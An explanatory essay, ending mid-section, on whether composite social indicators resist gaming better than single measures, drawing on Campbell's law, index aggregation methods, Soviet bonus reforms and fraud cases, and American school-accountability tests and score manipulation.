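# Gaming of composite social wellbeing indicators: do many measures resist it better than one?

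## Campbell's law and how a composite indicator is built

A composite indicator, or index, is a single score computed from several measurements. The United Nations' Human Development Index, for example, combines health, schooling and income into one number for each country. Governments and international bodies use such scores to compare places, to judge officials and sometimes to decide who gets money. Each of the underlying numbers is an indicator, a sign of something that nobody measures directly, as a test score is a sign of learning. Once jobs or budgets depend on an indicator, some people raise it in ways that do not improve, or even harm, what it represents. This is usually called gaming, and it includes lawful manoeuvres as well as fraud. Reformers have often responded by measuring more things at once. The question is whether several indicators are harder to game than one.

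### Campbell's law

In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), an essay mostly about measuring the effects of social programmes, the American social psychologist Donald T. Campbell proposed some "pessimistic laws". One, now known as Campbell's law, is that the more a society uses a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more the indicator comes under "corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The law combines two claims, that the indicator becomes a worse measure and that the work it measures also gets worse.

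Campbell admits that his evidence is mostly anecdotal, but some of the anecdotes are good. In Chicago, vote counting had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few, yet people distrusted the vote totals and trusted the census. Campbell thought they were right, because votes decided jobs, money and power, while until recently almost nothing had depended on the census, so nobody had much reason to corrupt it. His other good example is the police clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes that the police solve. Jerome Skolnick, a sociologist who studied police work in the 1960s, found that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, because each confession raised the rate. Skolnick believed that many of the confessions were false, which would mean that the practice distorted both the clearance rate and the burglars' sentences.

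Campbell devotes one sentence to the remedy of using many indicators. He writes that many commentators, himself included, "assume" that using several indicators, "all recognized as imperfect", will ease the problem, and he adds that V. F. Ridgway doubted it. He gives no evidence for either side. His qualification shows that he has in mind people who look at several numbers and mistake none of them for the goal, which is quite different from tying a bonus to a weighted formula.

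In a 1956 paper, summarized by James R. Martin, Ridgway worried that a manager facing several separate measures has to judge alone whether a gain on one outweighs a loss on another, and can relieve the pressure on one by slackening on the rest. A composite with explicit weights removes some of that freedom. But Ridgway also described a US Air Force composite that led to lower morale, antagonism between crews and distorted communication. He had only two cases of composites and reported trouble in one, so his evidence against them was hardly stronger than his evidence for them.

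Later writers on management still disagree. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, quote Andrew Likierman's advice to diversify metrics because "it's a lot harder to game several of them at once". Likierman's example is the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including mentoring, integrity and quality of work. The example doesn't show whether gaming fell afterwards.

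*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) is more careful about when adding measures reduces gaming. If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, adding even a crude measure of art gives the school less reason to drop that subject. But testing more subjects doesn't prevent cheating, since pupils can use the same trick on every test. Each new indicator is also one more that the designer must protect from gaming. On this view, the number of indicators matters less than whether they share a weakness, a condition that formal models of gaming try to define precisely.

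Goodhart's law, which people often quote as if it were the same as Campbell's, comes from monetary policy. Thomas and Uminsky recount that in the early 1970s several central banks picked monetary measures that had moved steadily with inflation and made them targets, and that in most cases the relationship then broke down. The economist Charles Goodhart concluded in 1975 that such a regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", as quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) stresses that the regularity was real, not a statistical fluke, but depended on the institutions in force when the data were collected. Goodhart's law can therefore hold even when nobody cheats, whereas Campbell's is about people who have something to gain from the number. The anthropologist Marilyn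 Strathern's popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", blurs this distinction.

### The forms of gaming

Gaming takes several forms. The most common is *effort substitution*, in which people shift work from unmeasured tasks to measured ones. Ridgway's production managers, for example, neglected repairs and maintenance while trying to set monthly output records, but they didn't lie or break any rules.

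A pass mark creates a *threshold effect*. Suppose a tax office must answer 95 percent of letters within thirty days. Clerks will hurry a letter that is twenty-eight days old and leave one that is already forty days old, because answering it no longer helps meet the target. Effort and any falsification concentrate on cases just below the threshold.

A *ratchet effect* occurs when a planner bases next year's target on this year's result, and people hold back because doing their best now would make the next target harder to meet. Thomas and Uminsky draw on a study of English health targets by Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, who found that ratchet effects, threshold effects and output distortion (their term for effort substitution) were already well documented in Soviet production targets.

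*Selecting who is counted* changes which people the number covers without changing how they are treated. Campbell describes an employment office that rated its staff by how many people they placed in jobs. The staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help, a tactic known as creaming. He also reports a rumour of a subtler version in remedial education, where a programme admits only the children who scored lowest on a first test. Some of them scored low because they were having a bad day, so their scores will rise on the second test even if they are taught nothing.

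*Redefinition* moves cases into or out of a category. Campbell cites several studies which concluded that President Nixon's crackdown on crime mainly affected the crime figures, because police left some offences unrecorded and downgraded others to less serious classes. *Falsification* is reporting false data, as with Skolnick's burglars. The two are not always clearly distinct, since a police officer who records a robbery as a theft might be doing either.

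An auditor who checks every record can catch falsification and perhaps redefinition, but may miss effort substitution, creaming or a ratchet, because these can leave every record accurate.

### From raw numbers to one score

The standard manual for building an index is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD wrote with the European Commission's research centre. It lists ten steps. Within those steps, how the builders choose, rescale, weight and combine the indicators does most to determine what people will later have an incentive to do.

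Builders of a composite indicator first define the concept and pick the indicators. The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* warns that this may take up to two thirds of the whole time, and recommends five to seven indicators for each dimension. If the builders leave something out, often because it is hard to measure, people can safely put less effort into it.

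Rescaling puts indicators measured in different units on a common scale. The most common method subtracts the lowest value in the data and divides by the range, so that the worst performer gets 0 and the best gets 1. In an invented district, for example, life expectancy is 79 years and 62 percent of pupils finish secondary school. Across the country's districts, life expectancy ranges from 70 to 80 years and completion from 50 to 90 percent. The district's health score is therefore (79 − 70) / (80 − 70) = 0.9, and its schooling score is (62 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.3.

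This step can make a district's score depend on other districts' results. If completion in the country's worst district drops from 50 to 40 percent, our district's schooling score rises from 0.3 to 0.44 although nothing in its own schools has changed. Builders can avoid this by fixing the end points in advance, but then someone has to choose them.

The next step is to choose weights, which the OECD calls "essentially value judgements" whatever method produces them. Most indexes weight everything equally, which is also a judgement. If two indicators measure nearly the same thing, equal weights count it twice. The choice of weights can change the results a good deal. The Handbook recomputes a United Nations index of technological achievement for 23 countries under five weighting methods, and Finland ranks first every time, while Norway ranks anywhere from fifth to sixteenth.

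A weight in any kind of average works as an exchange rate between measures, though people tend to read it as a statement of importance. In the invented district, 0.05 on the health scale is half a year of life expectancy, and 0.05 on the schooling scale is two percentage points of completion. With equal weights and a simple average, the index therefore treats half a year of life expectancy as worth two percentage points of completion. Nobody chose that rate, which results from the ranges in the data. The economist Martin Ravallion's critique of several well-known indexes starts from hidden exchange rates of this kind.

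### Four ways to combine

The method used to combine indicators determines how far a high value on one can make up for a low value on another, a property called compensability. In an example from Mazziotta and Pareto (2022), a country has high income but low life expectancy. If the index's builders think no amount of income should offset shorter lives, they need a method that prevents it.

The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by their number. It allows full compensation. The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the root, here the square root of health times schooling, and it allows less. A rule that all must pass sets a minimum for each dimension and allows none. Under such a rule every target is a veto target, meaning that failing it cancels the credit for all the others. A dashboard shows the numbers side by side and does not combine them at all. For the district with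 0.9 on health and 0.3 on schooling, the four give these results, together with the effect of a gain of 0.05 on either dimension:

| Way of combining | Result | Health up by 0.05 | Schooling up by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.60 | +0.025 | +0.025 |
| Geometric mean | 0.52 | +0.014 | +0.042 |
| All must pass (mark of 0.5) | Fail | Still fail | Still fail |
| Dashboard | 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.95 and 0.3 | 0.9 and 0.35 |

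Under the arithmetic mean, the district's officials have no reason to prefer schooling to health. They will improve whichever score is easiest to raise by 0.05, which may well be one that is already high. Under the geometric mean, a small gain in schooling raises the composite about three times as much as the same gain in health, because for small changes the ratio of the two effects equals 0.9 divided by 0.3. The lower the weak score is, the more a small gain in it raises the composite.

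The OECD makes the same point with two imaginary countries, one scoring 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and the other scoring 6 on all four. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. Raising one of the first country's 1s to 2 increases its geometric mean by 19 percent, while a one-point gain increases the balanced country's by 4 percent. The Handbook concludes that a country has more incentive to improve its weak areas when the index uses a geometric mean. Some builders use power means of negative order, described by Mariani (2024), which penalize imbalance more heavily. The simplest of these, the harmonic mean, gives the district a score of 0.45 and makes the gain in schooling worth about nine times the gain in health.

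All of this assumes that the score changes only when the schools do. Suppose the district has 1,000 pupils in the year group, of whom 620 finish. To raise completion from 62 to 64 percent, it can keep 20 more pupils until the end. It can also take 32 of the dropouts off the roll by falsely recording that they moved away, because 620 out of 968 is also 64 percent. Either way, the schooling score rises by 0.05 and the geometric mean by 0.042, whereas an arithmetic mean would rise by 0.025. The geometric mean therefore increases the reward for real and faked improvements in the weakest dimension by the same amount.

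An official who can fake only the health figures, and who pushes them to 1.0, raises the composite score by 0.05 under the arithmetic mean and by about 0.028 under the geometric mean. One easily faked indicator therefore cannot determine the whole score by itself. Whether that helps depends on which indicator is easy to fake, which the formula does not take into account.

The all-must-pass rule also has a threshold effect, and credit for every other dimension depends on reaching the threshold. The district, at 0.3 on schooling, gets nothing for improving to 0.35 or even 0.45, so its officials may reasonably give up. A neighbour at 0.48 can go from failing to passing with a gain of 0.02, whether real or invented.

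The dashboard avoids the arbitrary weights, which is why one school of statisticians, the non-aggregators in the Handbook's account, would stop there. It also leaves the 0.3 visible. But a minister who has to use it to award a single bonus must still decide how large a shortfall in schooling the good health figure makes up for. The minister is then applying unstated weights that nobody can inspect, and an official who guesses them correctly can game them like any others.

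### Telling a real gain from a false one

However the measures are combined, distinguishing the 20 pupils who stayed from the 32 who disappeared requires a second source of information. Campbell saw this in Texarkana, where a school programme paid private contractors according to their pupils' gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to questions that would be on the final test. They argued, correctly in a literal sense, that the agreed goal was a higher score on that one test. An outside evaluator uncovered the practice. When police failed to write down citizens' complaints, by contrast, the evasion was hard to check because there was no separate record of the complaints.

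Campbell wanted researchers to study both how such corruption comes to light and the indicators that seem to escape it. He names the American cost-of-living index among these. This example fits his law poorly, because earlier in the essay he lists the index as one that already influences government decisions. One possible reason for its good record is that nobody judges the bureau that collects the prices by what those prices show.

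Braganza (2019), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, gives the general principle that a measure that plays little part in the competition is not subject to its pressure, and so can show how far the official measure has drifted. The best candidates for a bigger index are often measures that have so far carried no reward or penalty. Once they are in the index, they carry one and are no longer independent. A government that adds every good measure it has may get a broader score but have no independent measure left to check it against.

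To judge whether a larger set of indicators resisted gaming, one has to know what independent measure of the same goal existed and how it changed while the official score was rising. One also has to know how the official measure and people's conduct changed when the authorities added indicators.

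## Soviet enterprise plans: from gross output to weighted bonus indicators

From about 1930 the Soviet state gave every factory an annual plan with the force of law, and directors earned bonuses and promotions by meeting it. For decades one number in the plan, gross output, counted for far more than the others. In 1965 the government began tying bonuses to several numbers at once, with weights fixed in advance. This change allows a rough before-and-after comparison of one dominant indicator with several weighted ones.

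### How a factory plan worked

The Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, set priorities. Planners turned these into quotas for the ministries, which divided them among their factories. A factory's plan covered production, investment, labour, finance and supplies, with four targets for labour alone. Gross output (*valovaia produktsiia*, or *val*) was the value at fixed prices of everything the factory made, including unfinished goods.

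Harrison's *Forging Success* (2010) takes its bonus figures from Joseph Berliner's 1957 study of Soviet managers. If monthly output fell one percentage point short of the plan, the director lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 percent of basic salary, and in individual cases up to 200 percent. A director whose factory was at 99 percent near the end of the month therefore had a strong incentive to make up the last one percent somehow.

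The plan's other targets did little to restrain this. Granick (1978) explains why in a conference draft, *Economic Innovation and Economic Management*. He assumes that managers cared only about their lifetime earnings, which he admits is unrealistic. In theory their bonuses reflected performance against the whole plan, but nobody had specified how much each target counted, and in practice bonuses depended overwhelmingly on val. Workers' earnings also rose with output per worker, so a director who neglected val for the sake of quality or cost risked losing his best workers as well as his bonus.

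Granick didn't think choosing val was stupid. After watching two fast-growing industries in Algeria, he concluded that a Soviet ministry of the early 1930s was doing well if it knew each plant's tonnage and headcount within a month or two. It could not get reliable figures on materials, costs or capital. Officials also lacked the staff to revise prices often, so profit would have been a poor guide. He thought the real alternative was no incentive pay.

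Val also did less harm in the 1930s, because bonuses were small. In the autumn of 1934 they made up only 4 percent of the earnings of managers and professional staff in heavy industry. Careers mattered more, and they depended on how superiors judged a manager's work as a whole. After 1940 promotions slowed, demotions became rare and bonuses grew, until a manager's expected earnings depended almost entirely on val.

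Kushnirsky's *Soviet Planning*, which draws on his almost fourteen years at a research institute of Gosplan, the state planning committee, describes how factories exploited val. Since val included unfinished goods, a factory could meet its plan by starting many products and completing few. Managers understated their unfinished goods when the planners were setting the target and overstated them when reporting results. Kosygin (1965), the Soviet prime minister, complained in *On Improving Industrial Management*, the speech presenting his reform, that low-quality goods nobody bought still counted towards the plan. The most famous example, a factory that filled a tonnage quota with one giant nail, comes from a magazine cartoon.

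From the 1940s onwards, Soviet economists also complained about the ratchet effect, in which managers held back to avoid a harder plan, but the statistical evidence for it is weak. If the effect had been strong, a ministry that easily beat its plan one year should have received a harder target and done worse against it the next. But in figures from the early 1950s, Granick found that ministries that did well one year tended to do well the next. He had no figures for individual enterprises, where most of the complaints came from.

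Harrison gives figures for 16 cases of false reporting. The lowest claim was 100 percent of the plan and the median was 100.9 percent, although exceeding the plan paid well. Managers may have kept their claims low because they feared a higher target, but they could also have chosen numbers just above 100 percent to avoid drawing attention to the lie.

### False reports

Russians called fictitious output *pripiski*, or "add-ons". Harrison studied it in two sets of once-secret records. One contains summaries of 59 trials from 1946–47, when a government decree had ordered a crackdown. The other contains 88 cases from 1943 to 1962 that Communist Party investigators considered proven. The average fraud was 25 percent of the plan in the trials and 22 percent in the party cases.

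Those averages rest on only 10 and 29 cases, and officials probably picked out the more serious ones, so the averages are a poor guide to the typical fraud. Émigrés had told earlier researchers that small deceptions were common and large ones rare, and Harrison thinks the archives record only a small part of all fraud, most of which was petty.

He classifies the party cases by how the manager covered the gap between the plan and real output:

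| Class | How the manager covered the gap | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Self-insurance | Used hidden reserves of equipment, labour or land | 5 |
| Coinsurance | Reported unfinished work as complete, with the buyer's consent, and caught up later | 21 |
| Simple fraud | Delivered substandard goods or invented output, with no intention of making up the difference | 15 |
| Joint venture | Arranged with the buyer to record fictitious sales or sell the same goods twice | 23 |
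| Unclassified | | 31 |

The numbers add up to more than 88 because some cases involved several kinds of fraud.

Self-insurance was the rarest class in the files, perhaps because it usually worked, but it could help managers meet a second target as well as the first. Managers who met their output quota with undeclared equipment or workers also appeared more productive, because productivity is output divided by inputs and they had left out some of the inputs. A cotton farm in Uzbekistan raised its reported yields in the same way, by growing part of the crop on undeclared land. A planner who checked both output and productivity was therefore relying on the same false declaration for both.

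Coinsurance depended on allies who would help conceal a false report. In August 1943 a tank factory in the Urals city of Cheliabinsk reported that it had completed the month's plan, but it didn't finish until September 15. It then completed September's plan two weeks late as well. The provincial party leaders found out and told the factory to catch up quietly rather than exposing it. The scheme probably came to light because the factory won third prize in a national competition and its workers, who knew it hadn't earned the prize, complained.

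In a joint venture, the buyer falsified its records too, so they matched the seller's. In November 1960 officials in the Ovruch district of Ukraine gave collective farms receipts for 2,000 tons of potatoes, to be delivered in the spring. The state procurement office paid the farms 340 rubles a ton. In spring there were no potatoes, so the farms "bought back" the missing crop at the retail price of 700 rubles a ton. The farms could then show that they had met their delivery plan, and the office could show that it had bought and sold 2,000 tons at the planned margin. The farms lost 720,000 rubles, and people in eastern Ukraine went without potatoes.

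### Riazan and Cheliabinsk

The same methods spread across whole provinces when the party leader, Nikita Khrushchev, promised that the Soviet Union would match American meat consumption per head by 1965. Annual meat deliveries would have to rise from 8 million tons to more than 20 million. Riazan, a rural province near Moscow, was to lead the campaign, which began in December 1958. Its party secretary, Aleksei Larionov, made enormous promises, Khrushchev publicly endorsed them, and other provinces then made their own.

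At first, reported deliveries rose very fast. Harrison describes farms slaughtering livestock, including horses, on a massive scale, while officials counted the same meat repeatedly as it moved between provinces and reported future deliveries as already made. One province could meet its plan by buying meat from its neighbours, but all the provinces couldn't do this at once. The promised meat didn't reach consumers, and in January 1961 the affair became a public scandal. Larionov shot himself, other regional leaders were disgraced and a few went on trial. In May the government made false accounting punishable by up to three years in prison.

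The campaign damaged farming as well as the statistics. By October 1960 Riazan's collective farms had 2.6 million rubles in the bank and debts of 350.2 million, according to the historian Oleg Khlevniuk, whom Harrison quotes. Many farms could no longer pay their peasants, who stopped coming to work. A target for herd size might have discouraged the slaughter, but it would not have prevented the double counting.

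Housing had a similar problem. In 1957 the government promised to end the urban housing shortage within ten to twelve years, and Cheliabinsk started building on a large scale. Builders there "finished" more than half of the 1960 plan in December. In the last days of that year the city's leaders accepted as complete 36 apartment blocks that lacked floors, plaster, water, drains and heating, and some that also had no roofs. They had done the same in the two previous years, and repairing the housing accepted in those years cost 27 million rubles. The year before, the city administration had also illegally cut its own construction plan, failed to complete even the reduced plan properly, and shared out a million-ruble bonus for success.

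Pressure from residents exposed the Cheliabinsk fraud, just as the missing meat had exposed the one in Riazan. Consumers had no plan to fulfil, whereas the officials who supervised a factory or farm usually needed its success for their own reports. The party was lenient even with those it caught, and four out of five of the party cases ended in a transfer to another job or something milder.

### The reform of 1965

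In September 1965 Kosygin proposed replacing gross output with the volume of goods that factories sold. He reasoned that if customers refused shoddy goods, a factory that made them would miss its plan. He also wanted fewer orders from above. Of the four labour targets (productivity, number of staff, average wage and total wages), only total wages would remain compulsory.

Sources count the remaining orders differently. The speech lists five headings: sales, the main assortment of goods, the wage fund, profit and profitability, and payments to and from the state budget. It then adds investment, new technology and supplies. *Kosygin Reforms*, an encyclopedia entry by Spechler, puts the total at seven but names eight. The counts differ mostly because of how the items are grouped. More importantly, the government increased the number of targets that determined a factory's bonuses while cutting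 the number that were compulsory.

Several indicators now determined bonuses within one enterprise, and officials set their weights in advance, at least for the current year. Granick considers this fundamentally new in Soviet history. Officials kept a close substitute for gross output and added measures of product quality and of the factory's inputs. Bonuses also rose from 8.9 percent of the earnings of managers and professional staff in industry in 1964 to about 27.5 percent in 1973.

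He interprets the weights as *shadow prices*, meaning implied values for things that have no market price. A formula by Berliner, which Kushnirsky reproduces as a simplified account of the system, makes this easier to see:

B = B₀ + W × [a(V − V₀) + b(P − P₀) + c(L − L₀)]

B is the factory's bonus fund for the year, B₀ is the amount in its five-year plan, and W is its wage bill in the year before the five-year plan began. V, P and L are the annual plan's targets for output growth, the profit rate and labour productivity growth. V₀, P₀ and L₀ are the five-year plan's targets for that year, and a, b and c are the weights.

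Suppose the wage bill is one million rubles, a is 0.4 and c is 0.6. Each extra percentage point of output growth in the annual plan adds 4,000 rubles to the fund, and each extra point of productivity growth adds 6,000. The director will give up a point of productivity for anything more than one and a half points of output. If planners want more productivity, they can raise c to 0.8, and the director will then want more than two points of output for each point of productivity. Like an arithmetic mean, the formula lets a gain on one indicator fully offset a loss on the other. Because it pays for annual targets above those in the five-year plan, it also gives the director some reason to admit what the factory can do.

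Granick judged that the government had designed a bonus scheme that could steer managers towards the trade-offs it wanted among measured goals. His evidence is mostly the design of the scheme and the size of the bonuses, not observations of how managers responded. Kushnirsky, who is much more critical of the reform, gives him some support. By the mid-1970s planners had noticed that when one indicator gained influence over the bonus fund, results on the others got worse. Managers evidently responded to the weights, but they also neglected whatever carried less weight, which is ordinary effort substitution.

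Innovation suffered most. Officials never found a way to measure new products and processes with a number that fit the bonus formula. Granick says the most they managed was to reduce how much bonus managers lost by innovating. He uses imports to show how little changed. In the early 1930s the Soviet Union had stopped importing one kind of equipment after another as its own factories learned to make it. But from 1965 to 1976, pipe and chemical equipment together remained about a third of the machinery, equipment and pipe that the country bought from the West. This evidence is indirect, and much of the demand for pipe came from oil and gas.

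He credits the success of the 1930s to superiors who could recognize innovation without having defined it in advance, and who could promote the people responsible. He may be right, but factories in the 1930s were also copying foreign designs, and their managers worked under a threat of demotion, and later of execution, that had largely disappeared by the 1960s. Comparing the two periods therefore can't show how much superiors' judgement contributed.

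The ratchet also persisted, although the government tried to fix annual targets five years ahead so that a good year wouldn't immediately lead to a harder plan. Granick found no serious evidence that individual enterprises ever received such targets. Ministries did, but in 1971–75 the figure in a ministry's five-year plan had no independent effect on the annual plan it eventually received.

### From sales to normative net output

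Replacing gross output with sales failed because sales reflect quality only if customers can refuse to buy, and most of these customers were other factories that depended on scarce supplies. Kushnirsky explains that they accepted whatever terms the supplier offered because late or missed deliveries could wreck their own plans.

Sales targets also changed what factories made. Managers began to favour products with many expensive materials and bought-in parts, since these raised the value of sales without much extra work. A factory could exceed its plan in rubles while producing fewer items than the plan required. Electricity and gas suppliers in danger of missing the annual target tried to sell as much energy as possible before the year ended, which was wasteful. In 1974–75 the government abolished the sales target for both industries.

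Elsewhere, planners usually responded to a distortion by adding another indicator. In 1973 they made labour productivity a compulsory target again. From 1976 they set a target for the share of a factory's products in the official top quality category. They also became stricter about deliveries, because factories had been making up for broken contracts with extra sales to other customers.

The new rule on deliveries stopped this kind of compensation. Suppose a factory plans to sell goods worth 100 million rubles, sells 8 million more than planned under some contracts and falls 5 million short on others. Its actual sales are 103 million, but Gosplan would count only 95 million when calculating its bonus. In 1979 this rule cut bonus funds by 128 million rubles, yet it had little effect on deliveries. Officials changed plans and prices so often during the year that they had trouble telling which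 factories had broken their contracts.

By then the central planners had taken back most of the control they had given up. The number of products with centrally planned allotments had fallen to about 2,700 by the end of the 1960s, but the 1981 plan covered roughly 4,000, almost the same as before the reform. *Soviet Central Planning* (Hewett, 1984) puts much of the blame on the ministries. The government still judged them by how much their factories produced, so they kept demanding output whatever the bonus formula rewarded. A ministry could dismiss a director, control his bonus or withhold favours. As long as the ministries' own targets stayed the same, changing the factories' indicators could have only a limited effect.

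In July 1979 the government tried again, with a decree that based bonuses mainly on labour productivity, product quality and completed deliveries. Kushnirsky counts five indicators that affected the bonus fund: output and employment (which together determine productivity), quality, deliveries and profit. He thought factories would still be able to make up for failure on one indicator with success on another.

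The main novelty was *normative net output*, a measure of output that leaves out the cost of materials. Most factories would now use it to calculate productivity. Many factories couldn't work out how much value they added to each product, so officials set a standard amount, or norm, for each product. They based it on the wages of production workers, an allowance for managers and other staff, and a standard profit. To calculate its net output, a factory multiplied the number of items it made of each product by that product's norm.

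A clothing factory might make a plain coat for 60 rubles, of which 40 are materials, and a coat with a fur collar for 110 rubles, of which 90 are materials. Under gross output or sales, the fur collar nearly doubles the coat's counted value. Under normative net output, both coats count as 20 rubles, so the factory gains nothing by adding fur. But if an elaborately stitched coat has a norm of 35 rubles, the factory has a reason to make that one, whether or not buyers want the stitching.

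Kushnirsky predicted this shift from material-intensive to labour-intensive products. The decree also limited the number of employees, but he expected factories to favour labour-intensive products even with a fixed staff. He was writing in 1981, too early to see the results. Three years later Hewett called the decree "virtually stillborn", so the new measure hardly had a proper trial.

Hewett reports that trade organizations rejected 500,000 televisions and 250,000 cameras intended for sale in 1984, eight years after quality became a compulsory target. Each figure equaled about 6 percent of a year's production. He gives no comparable figures from before 1965, so one can't tell whether quality had improved or declined. On fraud, interviews with émigrés indicate that false reporting continued, but Harrison has no comparable archival data for the years after 1962.

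## School accountability: from single tests to multiple measures

American schools offer better evidence on gaming than Soviet factories do, because a separate federal test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), measures learning with almost no reward or penalty attached. A sample of pupils in each state takes the test, and pupils and schools never receive their own scores.

By the turn of the century, researchers had many state results to check against NAEP. Kane and Staiger (2002), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures*, count 27 states that rewarded or penalized schools for their performance in 2001–02. Three quarters of Americans lived in those states.

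### Kentucky and Texas against the national test

Kentucky, an early adopter of school accountability, used several measures from the start. From 1992 its accountability index combined scores in mathematics, reading, science, social studies and writing with attendance and the shares of pupils who repeated a year or dropped out. Much of the testing used long written answers and folders of pupils' writing, which officials hoped would be harder to drill for than multiple choice. Schools that improved enough won cash for their staff. In those that did worst, the state put the entire staff on probation and sent in a "distinguished educator" to evaluate and help them (Education Week, 1998).

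Between 1993 and 1994, the average score across five subjects rose from 26.4 to 33.2 points in grade 4 and from 27.9 to 38.4 in grade 12, according to Education Week (1994).

RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, a 1998 study by Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron, examined whether such gains were real. In fourth-grade reading, scores on Kentucky's test rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation in two years, enough to take a pupil from the middle of the original group to above roughly three quarters of it. NAEP showed no gain. In mathematics, gains on the state test over four years were about four times as large as those on NAEP, where Kentucky improved about as much as the rest of the country. The ACT, a college-entrance exam, didn't reflect the gains either.

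Kentucky teachers surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) attributed the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills. This kind of preparation works in every tested subject, so having five subjects in the index did little to stop it. Attendance and dropout rates had no bearing on whether a reading score was inflated.

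A state's NAEP average can also rise because more pupils are excluded, even if nobody is trying to raise it. Kentucky's fourth-grade reading average rose by 5.9 points between 1994 and 1998, but Wise points out that the share of fourth graders left out of the average also rose, from 3.9 to 8.9 percent. Most of the excluded pupils had disabilities or limited English.

Texas produced a similar dispute. RAND's *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, published in 2000, found that fourth-graders in Texas had gained more on NAEP mathematics than fourth-graders nationally, but much less than they had gained on the state test. Eighth-graders in Texas had not gained more than their peers nationally. The state test showed the gap between white pupils and pupils of colour closing quickly, while NAEP showed it widening slightly.

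Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* replied that scores naturally rise more on a test that follows the state's curriculum than on a general one. The objection is fair, because pupils can learn what the state asks them to learn without doing much better on anything else. It probably explains some of the difference in Texas. It is less convincing for Kentucky, which had designed its reading and mathematics tests partly around NAEP's frameworks, and it doesn't easily explain why the racial gap was shrinking on one test and growing on the other.

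### Cheating and the pass mark

Comparing results on two tests can show that a gain is inflated but not how the inflation came about. In Chicago, researchers could study what happened inside classrooms. From 1996 the city held back pupils in certain grades who scored too low on the Iowa Tests, a commercial exam, and put schools on probation if too few of their pupils reached the national norm.

In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt looked for classrooms with two signs that a teacher had altered answer sheets. One was a jump in scores that disappeared the following year, as it would if the pupils had never learned the material. The other was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving the same run of answers, or getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. They estimated that serious cheating took place in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary classrooms each year, and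 found that its frequency changed a good deal in response to fairly small changes in incentives.

The city then let Jacob and Levitt test the method by having more than 100 classrooms retake the exam in spring 2002. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002) reports that scores dropped sharply in the classrooms the method had marked as likely cheaters. Classrooms with large gains but no suspicious answers kept their gains, as did classrooms picked at random. Most of the large gains were therefore not falsified. But the retest used the same kind of exam, so it couldn't show whether honest classrooms had learned mathematics or only how to pass that exam.

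Honest teachers also had a reason to divide their time unequally. The No Child Left Behind Act, a federal law signed in January 2002, judged schools mainly by the share of pupils who reached a pass mark called proficiency. Neal and Schanzenbach (2007), in *Left Behind By Design*, compared Chicago fifth-graders tested after the law with earlier pupils who had started from similar scores. They made the same comparison for sixth-graders tested after the city's 1996 reform. Pupils near the middle gained, the weakest did no better in reading or mathematics, and the evidence of gains among the strongest was mixed.

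This is a threshold effect, and some schools organized it openly. Neal and Schanzenbach quote a teacher from a newspaper article, who said, "We were told to cross off the kids who would never pass." The teachers then crossed off the students who would pass anyway and worked with those who remained.

One remedy is to give partial credit. Kentucky now awards a school nothing for a pupil at the lowest level, half a point at the second, one point at the third (proficient) and 1.25 at the top, according to the Kentucky Department of Education's *School Classification Accuracy* (2025). A pupil who moves from the lowest level to the second therefore adds half a point, the same as one who moves from the second to proficient. But the scale still has three thresholds, and a pupil who improves without crossing one adds nothing to this part of the score.

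New York's Regents exams, which pupils need to pass to graduate from high school, had an even more obvious threshold, a minimum passing score of 65. Teachers at the pupils' own schools graded the exams. The Stanford Graduate School of Education reports that pupils were five times as likely to score 65 as 64 in English, and fourteen times as likely in history. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2016) estimates that teachers inflated about 40 percent of the scores near the cutoffs.

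The teachers who inflated scores seem to have been trying to help their pupils. The practice was older than No Child Left Behind, and Dee and colleagues found little sign that pressure on schools or teachers had caused it. The final version of their study found that an inflated score raised a pupil's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of taking advanced courses by about 10. The extra marks could help a pupil who might otherwise have dropped out, but a stronger pupil who would have retaken the exam may have lost a reason to learn the material properly.

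New York changed how exams were graded but added no new measure. The state ended the rescoring of papers just below the pass mark, and other graders replaced the pupils' own teachers. Score tampering then appeared to stop, according to the Fordham Institute's *The causes and consequences of test score manipulation in New York*.

### Evidence that pupils learned more

Pupils may have learned something under accountability even where their scores were inflated. The best-known national evidence comes from Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob's *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (2011). Some states already penalised schools before the federal law, so the law changed less there than in other states. Dee and Jacob compared changes in NAEP scores between the two groups of states before and after 2002.

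By 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by about 0.23 of a standard deviation. Eighth-grade mathematics also improved somewhat, particularly among low-achieving pupils, but reading didn't. These estimates are valid only if the two groups of states would have continued on their earlier trends without the law, which nobody can prove. But because teachers had no reason to drill pupils for NAEP, the mathematics gain is much more likely to be real than a similar gain on a state test.

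David Deming and three colleagues followed pupils for longer in *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (2016), a study of Texas high schools in the 1990s. A school's weakest result set its rating, whether that was the pass rate in one subject for one group of pupils, the dropout rate or attendance. Some schools risked the bottom rating, Low-Performing, while others were trying for a better one, Recognized.

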